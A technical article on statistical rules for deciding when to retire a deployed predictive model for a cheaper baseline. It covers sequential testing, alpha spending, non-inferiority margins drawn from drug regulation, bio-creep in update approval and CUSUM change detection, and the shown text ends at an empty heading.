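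Pocock's rule seems better for retirement decisions than its reputation would suggest, because an operator can usually redeploy a model retired by mistake, whereas a trial's early result may change medical practice for good. But O'Brien and Fleming's rule is better at finding small deficits. If a half-point deficit lasts all year, their rule detects it about 95% of the time and Pocock's about 91%.

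The Haybittle-Peto rule is simpler. It requires a p-value of 0.001 or less at each interim review, which leaves nearly all of the error budget for the final one. With four reviews, the final test can still use 2.2%. The error rates are added up, so the limit holds however much the data from the reviews overlap. A 1-point deficit would cross this boundary at the first review about 70% of the time.

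Quarterly reviews are too far apart for this example, whichever rule the operator picks. A single test needs about 10,500 cases to detect a 1-point deficit with 90% power at the 2.5% level, and the first quarterly review comes after 13,000. Based on SAS's ratios, a plan using Pocock's rule with four reviews about three weeks apart would need at most 12,400 cases, and 7,300 on average if the deficit is real.

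### Spending functions and uneven label volumes

The original boundaries assume that reviews are equally spaced, but labels often arrive in bursts and reviews get moved. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced *alpha spending*, which allows for irregular timing. The operator chooses in advance how much of the total error α they will have used by each point in the plan, then calculates each threshold at the review.

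The formulas measure progress by *information time*, t, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the planned end. For most comparisons, t is the share of the planned cases that have arrived. In survival trials, it is the share of the expected deaths that have occurred, because patients who are still alive add little information. In a paired comparison of two models, the information likewise comes mainly from discordant cases, so the operator in the running example should divide the number of discordant cases so far by the 5,200 expected in the year.

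Lan and DeMets gave two spending functions that roughly reproduce the older boundaries:

Pocock type: α*(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien-Fleming type: α*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value it exceeds with probability α/2, which is 2.241 when α is 2.5%. After one quarter of the information, α*(t) is 0.89% under the first function and less than 0.001% under the second. At each review, the operator sets the threshold so that, if the two models were equally accurate, the chance of crossing at that review or any earlier one would be exactly α*(t).

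The University of Washington lecture works through a trial with 200 expected deaths and reviews after 58, 110 and 200 deaths. The information times of these reviews are 0.29, 0.55 and 1, and the O'Brien-Fleming type gives thresholds of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. An operator who expected 5,200 discordant cases and held reviews after 1,508, 2,860 and 5,200 would use the same thresholds, because the information times are the same.

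The operator still has to forecast how many labels will arrive over the year. If fewer arrive than planned, part of the error budget goes unused and the test loses power. If more arrive, the budget is used up before all the data are in. If cases are dependent, the plan also overstates how much information has arrived. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in online experiments at Meta, where the same users appear on consecutive days. They measured the correlation between days in experiments that gave both groups the same product, and replaced the number of days with a smaller effective number. Without that correction, the standard error is too small and the false positive rate exceeds its limit.

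### Futility and what a committee may override

A *futility boundary* is a threshold for stopping a comparison that is unlikely to succeed. If the results crossed it, the operator would stop trying to show that the baseline is better, which would save the cost of further shadow scoring and labelling.

The choice of boundary can determine whether a trial stops early. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyses a trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The trial measured a hazard ratio, the rate at which patients on one treatment got worse or died divided by the rate on the other. Under a Pocock-type plan, the trial would have stopped for futility at the second review, after 335 events, because the observed ratio of 0.88 was above the limit of 0.85. An O'Brien-Fleming-type plan needed a smaller trial, so its second review came earlier, after about 263 events.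 The observed ratio at that point was 0.87, below the limit of 0.88, so the trial would have continued.

Futility rules assume that the future will resemble the past. This is riskier for deployed models than for drugs, because a model's performance can change abruptly midway through a test, while a drug's effect seldom does. Suppose the incumbent and the baseline are exactly level after two quarters. If they stay level, the baseline has a 0.2% chance of crossing O'Brien and Fleming's final threshold, so stopping the test looks sensible. But if the next day the incumbent falls 1 point behind, the chance is 99%.

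The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, generally recommends *non-binding* futility rules, which a committee may ignore without raising the false-positive rate. A binding rule allows slightly lower thresholds for success, but the false-positive rate then stays within its limit only if the committee obeys the rule. Perini and colleagues warn that experimenters who ignore a futility signal under a binding design get extra chances of a false success that the design did not account for.

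A committee may also continue the test after the result crosses the success boundary. This takes longer but can't raise the false-positive rate. An operator might keep an incumbent that has lost the comparison because, for example, the baseline does badly on one group of patients. But the committee would break the error limit if it declared the baseline better when the result was short of the boundary.

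The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how harmful a delay can be. It tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had had heart attacks, and many doctors were already convinced that the drugs saved lives. In September 1988 its committee, which had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, saw 3 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The result would have crossed the harm boundary in the plan the committee had just approved (z of 3.43 against a threshold of 3.22), but the members decided to continue the trial whichever group was taking the drugs. Seven months later, 35 of the 48 events were in one group, and the committee learned that this group was taking the drugs. It stopped two of the three drugs. The University of Washington lecture concludes that hiding the groups from a committee is a mistake,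 because members then guess from what they already believe. An organisation that has invested in a complex model could make the same error.

The draft E20 guideline cites the council's older guideline on trial statistics, E9, for the common practice of capping the chance of a false positive at a level set in advance. Under the draft, sponsors should specify the number and timing of interim analyses before the trial begins, though the timing may shift slightly to fit the committee's calendar. Two of the draft's other points also apply to deployed models. Outcomes keep arriving after the data for a review have been collected, so the FDA asks for results both at the review and with all the data. Early stopping also exaggerates the measured effect. In the running example, an incumbent with a true deficit of 1 point can fail O'Brien and Fleming's first review only if its measured deficit is at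 least 1.12 points.

### How much power scheduled looks save

Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* gives the clearest comparison with anytime-valid tests. It simulates experiments with 500 people in each of two groups and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, running each test 100,000 times with a one-sided error limit of 5%.

| Test | Power with 14 looks | Power when checking after every observation |
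|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential, quadratic spending | 90% | not practical |
| Anytime-valid, six versions | 67% to 72% | 71% to 77% |
| Ordinary test with the error divided equally among looks | 75% | 40% |

A single test at the end would have had 94% power by the standard formula, so 14 scheduled looks reduced power by about 4 percentage points and anytime validity reduced it by at least 17. With 14 looks, even the crude method of dividing the error budget equally among them had more power than every anytime-valid version. Spotify uses group-sequential tests on its own platform, but theory predicts a gap of this size. An anytime-valid test reserves some of its error budget for looks that will never take place, and in these simulations its actual false-positive rate was only 1% to 3%.

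The advantage of group-sequential tests over anytime-valid tests depends on forecasting the sample size accurately. When Spotify's simulated experiments ran past the planned size, the group-sequential tests' false-positive rate rose to 7% or 8%. When the experiments ended short of it, the power of a test with most of its error budget reserved for the end fell to about 72%, no better than that of the anytime-valid tests.

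Power at a fixed sample size is also an incomplete measure. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) compares an anytime-valid test with a fixed test that needs 2,676 observations for 95% power at a 1% error level. The anytime-valid test has only 73% power at that sample size, but it often stops much earlier and so needs fewer observations on average. If it hasn't stopped by 2,676 observations, it can continue. Both properties are useful to an operator who receives data continuously.

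*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) further undermines the power argument. After each observation, its method calculates the chance that a fixed-size test will reject at its planned end, assuming that the two options are equal from then on. If they really are equal, the expected value of this chance after the next observation is always its current value. If it starts at 2.25%, the fixed test's error rate, then by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 90% is at most 2.25/90, or 2.5%. The operator can therefore check after every case and stop at 90%, provided the final test is run at 2.25% instead of 2.5%. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) argues similarly against the supposed trade-off.

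Most of the power that group-sequential tests save comes from having a fixed end, and an operator can get that saving without restricting when they check the results. Perini and colleagues left anytime-valid tests out of their comparison because the result depends heavily on how one adapts an open-ended test to a deadline. On about 2,000 online experiments, their group-sequential rule cut the average length from 14 days to 8, with a 10% limit on false positives. In simulations, O'Brien and Fleming's rule averaged 9.0 days and Pocock's 9.4. These are large savings over a single test at the end, but these results don't show whether continuous checking would have saved more.

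### Renewing the budget every year

Unlike a trial, a deployment usually has no end date. After the fourth review, the operator has spent the whole error budget and must renew it to keep testing. Spotify's *always valid inference* recommends anytime-valid tests for experiments that run indefinitely, although the company prefers group-sequential tests elsewhere.

If the error budget is renewed each January and the count restarts from zero, each year's test is independent of the others, and the overall chance of a false retirement grows with every year. This assumes that the two models are equally accurate throughout.

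| Years in service | False retirement, 2.5% a year | False retirement, 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 12% | 23% |
| 10 | 22% | 40% |
| 20 | 40% | 64% |

The operator could cap the lifetime total at 2.5% by allocating half of it to the first year and halving the allowance each year after that. By the fifth year, the allowance would be 0.08% across four reviews. Dividing it equally gives a threshold of about 3.55 at each review. A 1-point deficit would cross that threshold at the first review only about half the time, so the cap would often leave the worse model in use for another quarter.

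That trade-off is probably not worthwhile. The table assumes the two systems perform equally well, in which case the only harm from a false retirement is the disruption of switching. If the incumbent is even half a point better, its chance of failing any of Pocock's four reviews is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Few models stay in service for ten years, and even fewer match a rival's performance exactly for that long.

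Declines that begin partway through a year are a more serious problem. Suppose the incumbent leads the baseline by 3 points in the first quarter and trails by 1 point afterwards. It gains 390 net wins by the end of March and loses 130 in each later quarter, so the two systems finish the year level. Because the early lead offsets the later losses, the operator is unlikely to detect the decline until the first review of the next year. By then it has lasted 52 weeks and caused about 520 extra wrong decisions.

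Testing each quarter's cases separately avoids this. If the 2.5% is divided equally among the four reviews, each requires a z of 2.50, and a 1-point deficit that lasts a whole quarter exceeds that threshold 87% of the time. Detection would usually take 13 to 26 weeks, depending on when in the quarter the decline began. Separate tests are worse at finding small deficits, and would detect a half-point deficit lasting all year only about two times in three. An operator who fears a sudden failure should accept that loss, but one who expects slow erosion has more reason to accumulate data across quarters.

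### Reviews called because results look bad

Spending functions let the operator add or move reviews, but only for reasons unconnected with the results. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* (Stallard, Todd and colleagues, 2020) states this condition. Under it, the operator can move a review because the chair is on holiday, but can't add an emergency review in response to three bad weeks. The draft E20 guideline also excludes changes that a committee proposes after unexpected interim results.

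Suppose the operator has planned four reviews under Pocock's rule but also watches a weekly dashboard and calls an emergency review whenever z passes 2.36. The operator is now in effect holding 52 reviews a year, which raises the chance of a false retirement from 2.5% to about 7%, even if they call only one emergency review. If the emergency review applies an ordinary 2.5% test, with its threshold of 1.96, the chance is about 16%.

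An operator who knows that people will watch the dashboard can plan for 52 weekly reviews in advance. This raises Pocock's threshold to about 2.8, but a 1-point deficit present from the start would still typically reach it in the eighth week, five weeks before the first quarterly review.

The other option is to keep quarterly reviews and reserve part of the error budget for emergencies. A reserve of 1% would allow one extra comparison a year, using only cases that arrive after the operator requests it. At 80% power, that comparison needs about 10,000 cases, or ten weeks of data, to detect a 1-point deficit, so it is useful only if the next scheduled review is more than ten weeks away. For a sudden, severe failure, the operator could instead use the reserve for an anytime-valid alarm. Such an alarm has lower power, but as Spotify points out, this hardly matters when the decline is large.

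## Making the complex model justify its cost with a margin

Continuous and scheduled tests differ in when the operator may look at the results, but both usually start from the same *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the baseline is no better than the incumbent. The operator keeps the incumbent until the data give enough evidence to reject that assumption. Some statisticians think this starting assumption matters more than the choice of test. If the incumbent costs more to run, they would keep it only if it outperforms the baseline by some minimum amount.

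Drug regulators use a similar quantity, the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest acceptable shortfall in performance. For an operator, the margin is the most accuracy they would give up for a cheaper and simpler model. In the running example, it is 1 percentage point.

### Three rules, one set of data

Suppose the operator estimates the incumbent's lead over the baseline and puts an interval around it, with a 5% chance of error at each end. They could apply any of three rules:

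- **Rule A** retires the incumbent only if the data show that the baseline is better. The whole interval must be below zero.
- **Rule B** retires the incumbent if the data show that the baseline is less than 1 point worse. The top of the interval must be below 1 point.
- **Rule C** retires the incumbent unless the data show that it leads by more than 1 point. It stays only if the bottom of the interval is above 1 point.

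The table gives the chance of retirement at a single review, first with 1,500 labelled cases and then with 6,200.

| Incumbent's true lead | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 points | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 21%, under 0.1% |
| 0 points | 5%, 5% | 34%, 80% | 99.8%, nearly 100% |
| −1 point | 34%, 80% | 79%, nearly 100% | nearly 100%, nearly 100% |

All these figures use the same paired comparison and 5% error limit. If the models are equally accurate, Rule A almost never retires the incumbent, Rule B needs about 6,200 cases to have an 80% chance of doing so, and Rule C does so at almost every first review. The choice of rule affects the outcome more than the choice of statistical test does. The drawback of Rule C is that it needs about 1,500 cases to have an 80% chance of keeping an incumbent that leads by 3 points.

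Rule A can disagree with the other two rules however much data there is. If the incumbent leads by half a point, Rule A will almost never retire it, while Rules B and C both will once there are enough cases. Rules B and C disagree only while the interval still contains 1 point, in which case B keeps the incumbent and C retires it. With one week's 1,000 cases, Rule C retires an incumbent with a 3-point lead 36% of the time, and Rule B keeps one that trails by 1 point just as often.

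*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules for releasing a model update to show how much the choice of null hypothesis matters. Each rule sets a tolerance for how much worse the update may be than the current model. A "no detected harm" rule releases the update unless the data show that its shortfall exceeds the tolerance. A non-inferiority rule releases it only if the data show that the shortfall is within the tolerance. In one calculation, the true shortfall is four times the tolerance and the standard error is half the shortfall. The no-detected-harm rule still releases the update 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

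In simulations with 32 groups of cases and 512 examples from each, the no-detected-harm rule released a harmful update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority rule. These releases would have done little damage, because the update exceeded the tolerance by only a tenth, and in only one group. The more worrying result is that the no-detected-harm rule released the update more often as groups were added, up from 92.7% of trials with a single group, because correcting for more tests makes harm harder to prove.

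The non-inferiority rule also has a weakness, because it keeps the old model when there are too few data to prove anything. This happened in every run when Zhang and colleagues tried it on a public digit dataset. With so few data, Rule A would likewise keep a failing incumbent, and Rule C would favour an unproven baseline.

Repeated looks usually raise the chance of a false positive, but under Rule C they raise the chance that a worthwhile incumbent fails. Even with a 3-point lead, an incumbent that must pass a fresh review every 1,500 cases has only about a 40% chance of passing four in a row. Quarterly reviews of 13,000 cases almost remove that risk, but an incumbent with a 2-point lead would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least one of four. That chance rises to about 90% with a lead of 1.5 points, even though such a lead is more than enough to justify the incumbent's cost.

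Rule B therefore seems the best default for an operator who has only a few weeks of data, and Rule C is reasonable for one who reviews large batches and can easily reinstate the incumbent. Rule A makes sense only if the incumbent costs no more than the baseline or if switching is very disruptive. (Bank supervisors have their own view of who should carry the burden of proof, which a later section covers.)

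Rule B can also need fewer labels than these figures suggest. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) starts from the fact that two models' accuracies cannot differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. The operator can count disagreements without knowing any outcomes. If the two models disagreed on clearly less than 1% of cases, the operator could retire the incumbent under Rule B without any labels. In the running example they disagree on at least 10%. If each case has only two possible answers, the operator needs labels only for the cases where the models disagree, about 620 of the 6,200.

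In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels, and the audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when labelling cases at random. But those experiments mostly compared versions of similar models. A neural network and a points score will usually disagree more often, so the reduction in labels for a retirement decision is probably smaller.

### Setting the margin from costs

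The incumbent's extra accuracy just pays for its extra cost when

required lead = extra cost per case / cost of one wrong decision

Suppose the incumbent costs $12,000 a year more than the baseline for computing, $30,000 more for maintenance such as retraining and repairing data feeds, and $10,000 more for staff time spent explaining its decisions. Over 52,000 cases a year, the extra $52,000 comes to $1 a case. If a wrong decision costs $100 on average, the incumbent must be at least 1 percentage point more accurate than the baseline to justify its extra cost.

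The required lead depends heavily on the cost of an error. At $33 an error, it is 3 points, so the incumbent was barely worth deploying in the first place. At $1,000 an error, it is 0.1 points. Rule B would then need about 620,000 cases, or nearly 12 years of data, for an 80% chance of retiring an incumbent that is only as accurate as the baseline. Rule C would need only about 730 cases to keep an incumbent with a 3-point lead, but about 39,000 to keep one with a half-point lead, which is well worth having when errors are that expensive. The choice between Rules B and C therefore matters more when errors are expensive, because it takes much longer to collect enough data to decide whether to keep the incumbent.

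Explainability is the hardest item to price. Part of it appears as staff time, as in the example. Part of it may appear as accuracy, if staff who can see how a points score reached its answer catch more of its mistakes, and the operator should then count it in the comparison and leave it out of the margin. If the law requires an explanation that the incumbent can't give, no lead is large enough. Whatever is left is a judgement, and the operator can at least write it down as a number of points. (Expected-cost rules, which the section after next covers, do this accounting more fully.)

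Machine learning studies often base the margin on measurement precision instead. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points because that is the smallest difference it can reliably detect with 2,000 items, and it recommends a smaller margin where errors have serious consequences. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses the larger of half the effect to be preserved and twice the standard error. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses 0.005 AUROC, partly because any smaller difference would be within the variation between training runs.

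These choices are sensible for research but risky for deciding when to retire a system. In the running example, the operator can reliably detect a difference of 2 points with 1,500 cases. If the operator set the margin at 2 points for that reason, Rule B could retire the complex model despite a lead of 1.9 points, causing nearly 1,000 extra errors a year. Those errors would cost almost $99,000, while retiring the model would save $52,000.

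A single margin for overall accuracy can also hide harm to one group. The operator could require the baseline to be within 1 point of the complex model for every group of patients or customers. Zhang and colleagues show that this needs no correction for the number of groups, because the baseline has to pass every test. But it needs far more data. With five groups of equal size and two equally accurate models, the operator needs about 56,000 cases, more than a year's worth, for an 80% chance that the baseline passes all five tests.

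### What drug regulators require of a margin

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is not much worse than an established one. Regulators accept such trials mainly when it would be unethical to give patients a placebo. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the same kind of test for a candidate model that is simpler, cheaper or easier to interpret. Rule B is based on this reasoning.

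The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two margins. M1 is the established drug's entire effect compared with a placebo, which analysts estimate cautiously from past trials. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect. M2 can't be larger than M1, because a new drug that falls short of the established one by more than M1 may not work at all.

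The FDA's review of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, shows the steps. In past trials, the established drug streptokinase had reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. Reviewers set M1 at 2.1 points, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. They decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in deaths that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

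Keeping half of the effect is common in heart-disease trials, and the FDA says this is at least partly because a stricter standard would make trials impractically large. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) rejects that kind of reasoning. It says that a fraction of an effect is not in itself a clinical justification, and that if a feasible trial can't rule out a loss that matters, sponsors should admit this instead of picking a margin they can achieve.

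The European position looks right for deployed models. Suppose staff are right on 80% of cases without any model. The incumbent's benefit at launch was then 8 points, and a requirement to keep half of that benefit would allow a margin of 4 points. Rule B would have retired the incumbent on its first day, when it led the baseline by 3 points.

The two regulators also disagree about whether a new drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows it, for example if the drug has fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency does not accept such advantages until the trial has demonstrated them. An operator can reasonably follow the FDA and widen the margin for lower running costs, which can be checked on invoices, but follow the European agency on easier maintenance and wait until the baseline has been in service long enough to check.

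### Why drift undermines a historical margin

M1 comes from past trials, so it is valid only if the established drug still works as well as it did then. Regulators call this the *constancy assumption*. The FDA's example is ACE inhibitors for heart failure, which reduced deaths in trials. Doctors have since added other drugs to the standard treatment, and nobody knows whether the old effect is still there. E10, an international guideline on control groups that the FDA also publishes, therefore limits the margin to the smallest effect that the established drug can reliably be expected to have in the new trial.

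Drift violates the constancy assumption. If the incumbent's accuracy had fallen from 88% to 80%, it would be no better than unaided staff. A baseline within 1 point of it might be 79% accurate, and the operator would have shown only that the baseline nearly matches a model that no longer helps.

Measuring both models on the same recent cases gives a valid estimate of the gap between them, but it doesn't show that either is useful. According to the European Medicines Agency, the best design scientifically is a three-group trial that includes a placebo, though this is often hard to justify ethically. Shadow scoring mostly removes the ethical problem, because an operator can score a trivial rule, such as "approve every application", without acting on it.

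The FDA faced a related problem because deaths in the placebo groups of the streptokinase trials had been declining, so it could no longer safely assume a fixed reduction in percentage points. For later drugs of this type, it used a relative margin. The tenecteplase trial had to show that deaths were less than 1.14 times as frequent as with the established drug, and the upper confidence limit on that ratio was 1.104.

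Operators who set margins from costs should generally express them in percentage points. At launch, the incumbent's error rate was 12% and the baseline's was 15%, so the incumbent avoided a fifth of the baseline's errors and led by 3 points. If the cases became easier and the baseline's error rate fell to 5%, an incumbent that still avoided a fifth of the errors would lead by only 1 point. Its relative lead would be unchanged, but it would now only just cover its cost.

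Careless measurement also affects the three rules differently. The FDA warns that sloppy trials tend to make two drugs look alike, which helps a poor drug pass. Suppose each case has two possible outcomes and clerks record the wrong one in a random 10% of cases. An incumbent's true lead of 3 points then appears as 2.4 points. With 1,500 cases, the chance of retiring the incumbent under Rule C rises from 21% to 47%. Under Rule A, the same errors would delay the retirement of an incumbent that was worse than the baseline. Operators who adopt a margin therefore need better outcome data than those who don't.

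### Bio-creep

A single retirement under Rule B should reduce performance by no more than the margin, but the losses from repeated replacements can add up to much more, a problem drug researchers call *bio-creep*. An organisation might replace the incumbent with a points score that is 0.9 points worse, then replace that with a shorter score that is another 0.9 points worse. After four such steps it would have lost 3.6 points, more than the incumbent's original lead, although every step was within the 1-point margin.

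Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for medical software whose maker keeps proposing new versions. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. They compared six policies, averaging each over 50 runs:

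- approve every version
- keep the first version for good
- test each version against the most recently approved one
- test each version against the first one
- limit the expected number of bad approvals
- limit bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements

One simulation was designed to cause bio-creep. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from step to step. Any single change was acceptable, but two in a row made the software worse on both measures. The simulation ran for 200 steps, with 200 new patients at the first step and ten more at each later one. Another simulation ran for 100 steps, with proposals that improved for the first 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved.

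| Policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Test against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals | 77.7% | 79.9% |

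Testing against the latest approved version lost 7 points during the steady decline. Testing against the first version prevented that, but once the software had improved, it allowed quality to fall almost back to its starting level. Only the two policies with error limits did well in both simulations. The steady decline was designed to produce bio-creep, so these results show that it can happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

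The policy that limits the number of bad approvals tests a new version against every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and rejects it at the first failure. Each set of tests uses part of an error budget, which caps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 steps at 0.2. That part becomes available again when the tests drop out of the window. The policy that limits the ratio works similarly, but the developer gets extra budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

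This protection also slows good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the period was 75.3% with a limit on the number of bad approvals, 77.1% when testing against the latest version, and 79.0% when approving everything. Feng and colleagues concede that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

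Drift is a more serious problem for these policies. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the policy that limits the number of bad approvals averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never changing the software. The policy approved versions that looked better at certain times but were worse overall. These policies therefore offer the least protection when the ranking changes, which is usually why an operator is considering retirement.

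*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier error limits hold only if the data distribution stays the same, and studies approval policies that limit cumulative losses when it shifts. Balachandran spreads one error budget over an unlimited series of updates, which limits the chance of ever wrongly certifying a version as within tolerance. But even if every certification is correct, losses within tolerance can add up when each version is compared only with the one before it.

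*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) considers developers who must reuse a single test set. They learn something about the test set from each result, so later versions may do well on it by luck. The paper's method therefore tells developers only whether each version passed. Ten rounds of pass or fail can lead to at most 1,023 different proposals, and the method limits the chance of even one bad approval across all of them.

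An operator who tests many simple baselines on the same data also risks accepting a bad one by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Testing each at the usual significance level and releasing any that passed released a bad candidate in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. An operator should therefore name the baseline in advance or divide the allowed error rate among the candidates.

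### Choosing a margin to suit the answer

Critics of non-inferiority tests object that whoever sets the margin can decide the result. Suppose the incumbent leads by 1.2 points after 6,200 cases, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.86. A manager who wants to retire it can apply Rule B with a margin of 2 points, and one who wants to keep it can apply Rule C with a margin of 0.5 points. Both could present their result as statistically significant.

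According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies similarly complained that the FDA's 2010 draft guidance defined M2 vaguely and subjectively, and the final version didn't redefine it. EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical industry statisticians, proposed requiring only M1. That would remove the subjective step, but meeting M1 shows only that a drug has some effect. An operator choosing between two working models has to decide how much accuracy the savings are worth, which can't be settled by statistics alone.

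The better reply is to set the margin before anyone knows which side it will help. The FDA does not accept a non-inferiority claim if the sponsor set the margin after seeing the results, and the European Medicines Agency strongly discourages changing a margin later because it is hard to prove that the data did not influence the change. For a deployed model, the natural time to set it is before launch. The organisation has just argued that the incumbent is worth its cost, so it should be able to say how large a lead over the baseline justifies that cost. It can also check that the incumbent leads by that margin. In the running example, this takes about 1,500 test cases, more than twice as many as showing that the incumbent is better than the baseline by any amount.

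A margin fixed at launch can go out of date. If computing and maintenance became cheaper and the incumbent's extra cost halved to $26,000 a year, the required lead would fall to half a point. The operator can instead fix the formula at launch and have the finance department update the costs once a year, without seeing the accuracy figures, so that the margin changes only when the costs change.

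## Detecting the moment performance changed

A margin sets how large a lead the incumbent needs, but the test data may still include months when the incumbent was doing well. Advocates of *changepoint detection* assume that a model works until something happens, such as a supplier changing a data feed, and that its earlier results then stop mattering. They therefore favour a rule that responds to the change and leaves the earlier months out of the average.

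The idea comes from factory quality control. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes Walter Shewhart's control chart, which raises an alarm the first time a single measurement falls outside set limits. A rule that retires the incumbent the first week the baseline leads by a set amount works the same way. If the operator accepts an average of one false alarm in ten years, the required lead is 2.9 points in a single week, and the rule takes about 34 weeks to detect a 1-point deficit. Detection is slow because the rule ignores every earlier measurement. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed accumulating evidence across measurements instead.

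### How CUSUM works

Page's method is called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In the running example, the operator would apply it to discordant cases as follows:

1. Choose two rates at which the baseline wins discordant cases, one for before the change and one for after.
2. Start a score at zero.
3. After each discordant case, divide the probability of that result under the "after" rate by its probability under the "before" rate, and add the logarithm of the answer to the score.
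4. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, h.

Without step 4, the CUSUM score would be the logarithm of Wald's ratio. Step 4 is like a backer topping the gambler's money up to $1 whenever it falls below that, so the incumbent's good years can't leave the gambler almost broke. After 26 good weeks, the ordinary $1 bet needed about 188 bad weeks to raise an alarm, whereas a CUSUM score is still close to zero when the decline begins.

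But the backer's money is free, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and a false alarm will eventually happen. Statisticians therefore measure how often false alarms happen by the *average run length*, the mean time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. A higher threshold lengthens both the average run length and the detection delay.

### Two detectors for the same decline

At selection the baseline won 35% of discordant cases, and after the drift it wins 55%. An operator could tune a CUSUM to that change. They could also tune it to the question that matters for retirement, using 50% (equally accurate models) as the "before" rate and 55% as the "after" rate. The standard approximations are

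average run length ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / I₀

average delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / I₁

where I₀ is the average amount that step 3 takes off the score per discordant case before the change, and I₁ is the average amount it adds afterwards. Ten years of data contain 52,000 discordant cases, so the operator sets the first formula equal to 52,000, solves for h and puts the result into the second.

| | 35/55 detector | 50/55 detector |
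|---|---|---|
| Score when the baseline wins | +0.452 | +0.095 |
| Score when the incumbent wins | −0.368 | −0.105 |
| I₀ | 0.0808 | 0.00503 |
| I₁ | 0.0831 | 0.00501 |
| Threshold h | 8.35 | 5.59 |
| Average delay in discordant cases | 88 | 917 |
| **Average delay in weeks** | **0.9** | **9.2** |

The 35/55 detector reacts in about a week and the 50/55 detector in about nine weeks. The second takes much longer because a single case provides little evidence about whether the true rate is 50% or 55%. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a shift of the same size relative to the noise, and it isn't visible by eye.

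The formulas ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last case carries the score past the threshold. For a change from 50% to 60% with an average run length of 500, they give a delay of 84 observations. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) reports a worst average delay of 91 in simulations of that case, so the approximation seems accurate enough for planning.

### What average run length promises

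A CUSUM detector with an average run length of ten years can still raise a false alarm early. Its false alarms arrive at a nearly constant rate, so the chance of one is about 10% in the first year and 63% within ten years. In principle, a rule with the same average run length could have a much higher early risk. For example, a rule that tosses a coin at launch and raises an alarm immediately on heads, or after 20 years on tails, has a 50% chance of a false alarm at launch. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) examines this gap between the average run length and the early risk.

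The average run length still suits a deployment with no end date. If the operator instead limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, as Shin and colleagues note. A model that failed in its fifth year would then stay in use longer after failing than one that failed in its first. With a fixed average run length, the worst-case delay is the same in every year.

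CUSUM also compares well with restarting the betting test each quarter, which took 9 to 21 weeks to detect a decline with a 5% limit on false retirements each year. A 50/55 CUSUM detector with an average run length of 20 years has about the same yearly risk of a false retirement, and it takes 10 to 11 weeks on average to detect the decline, even if the decline begins at the worst moment.

A longer run length between false alarms adds little detection delay when the change is large. Moving from one false alarm in ten years to one in a hundred years adds about two days to the 35/55 detector's delay, but four and a half weeks to the 50/55 detector's.

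### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

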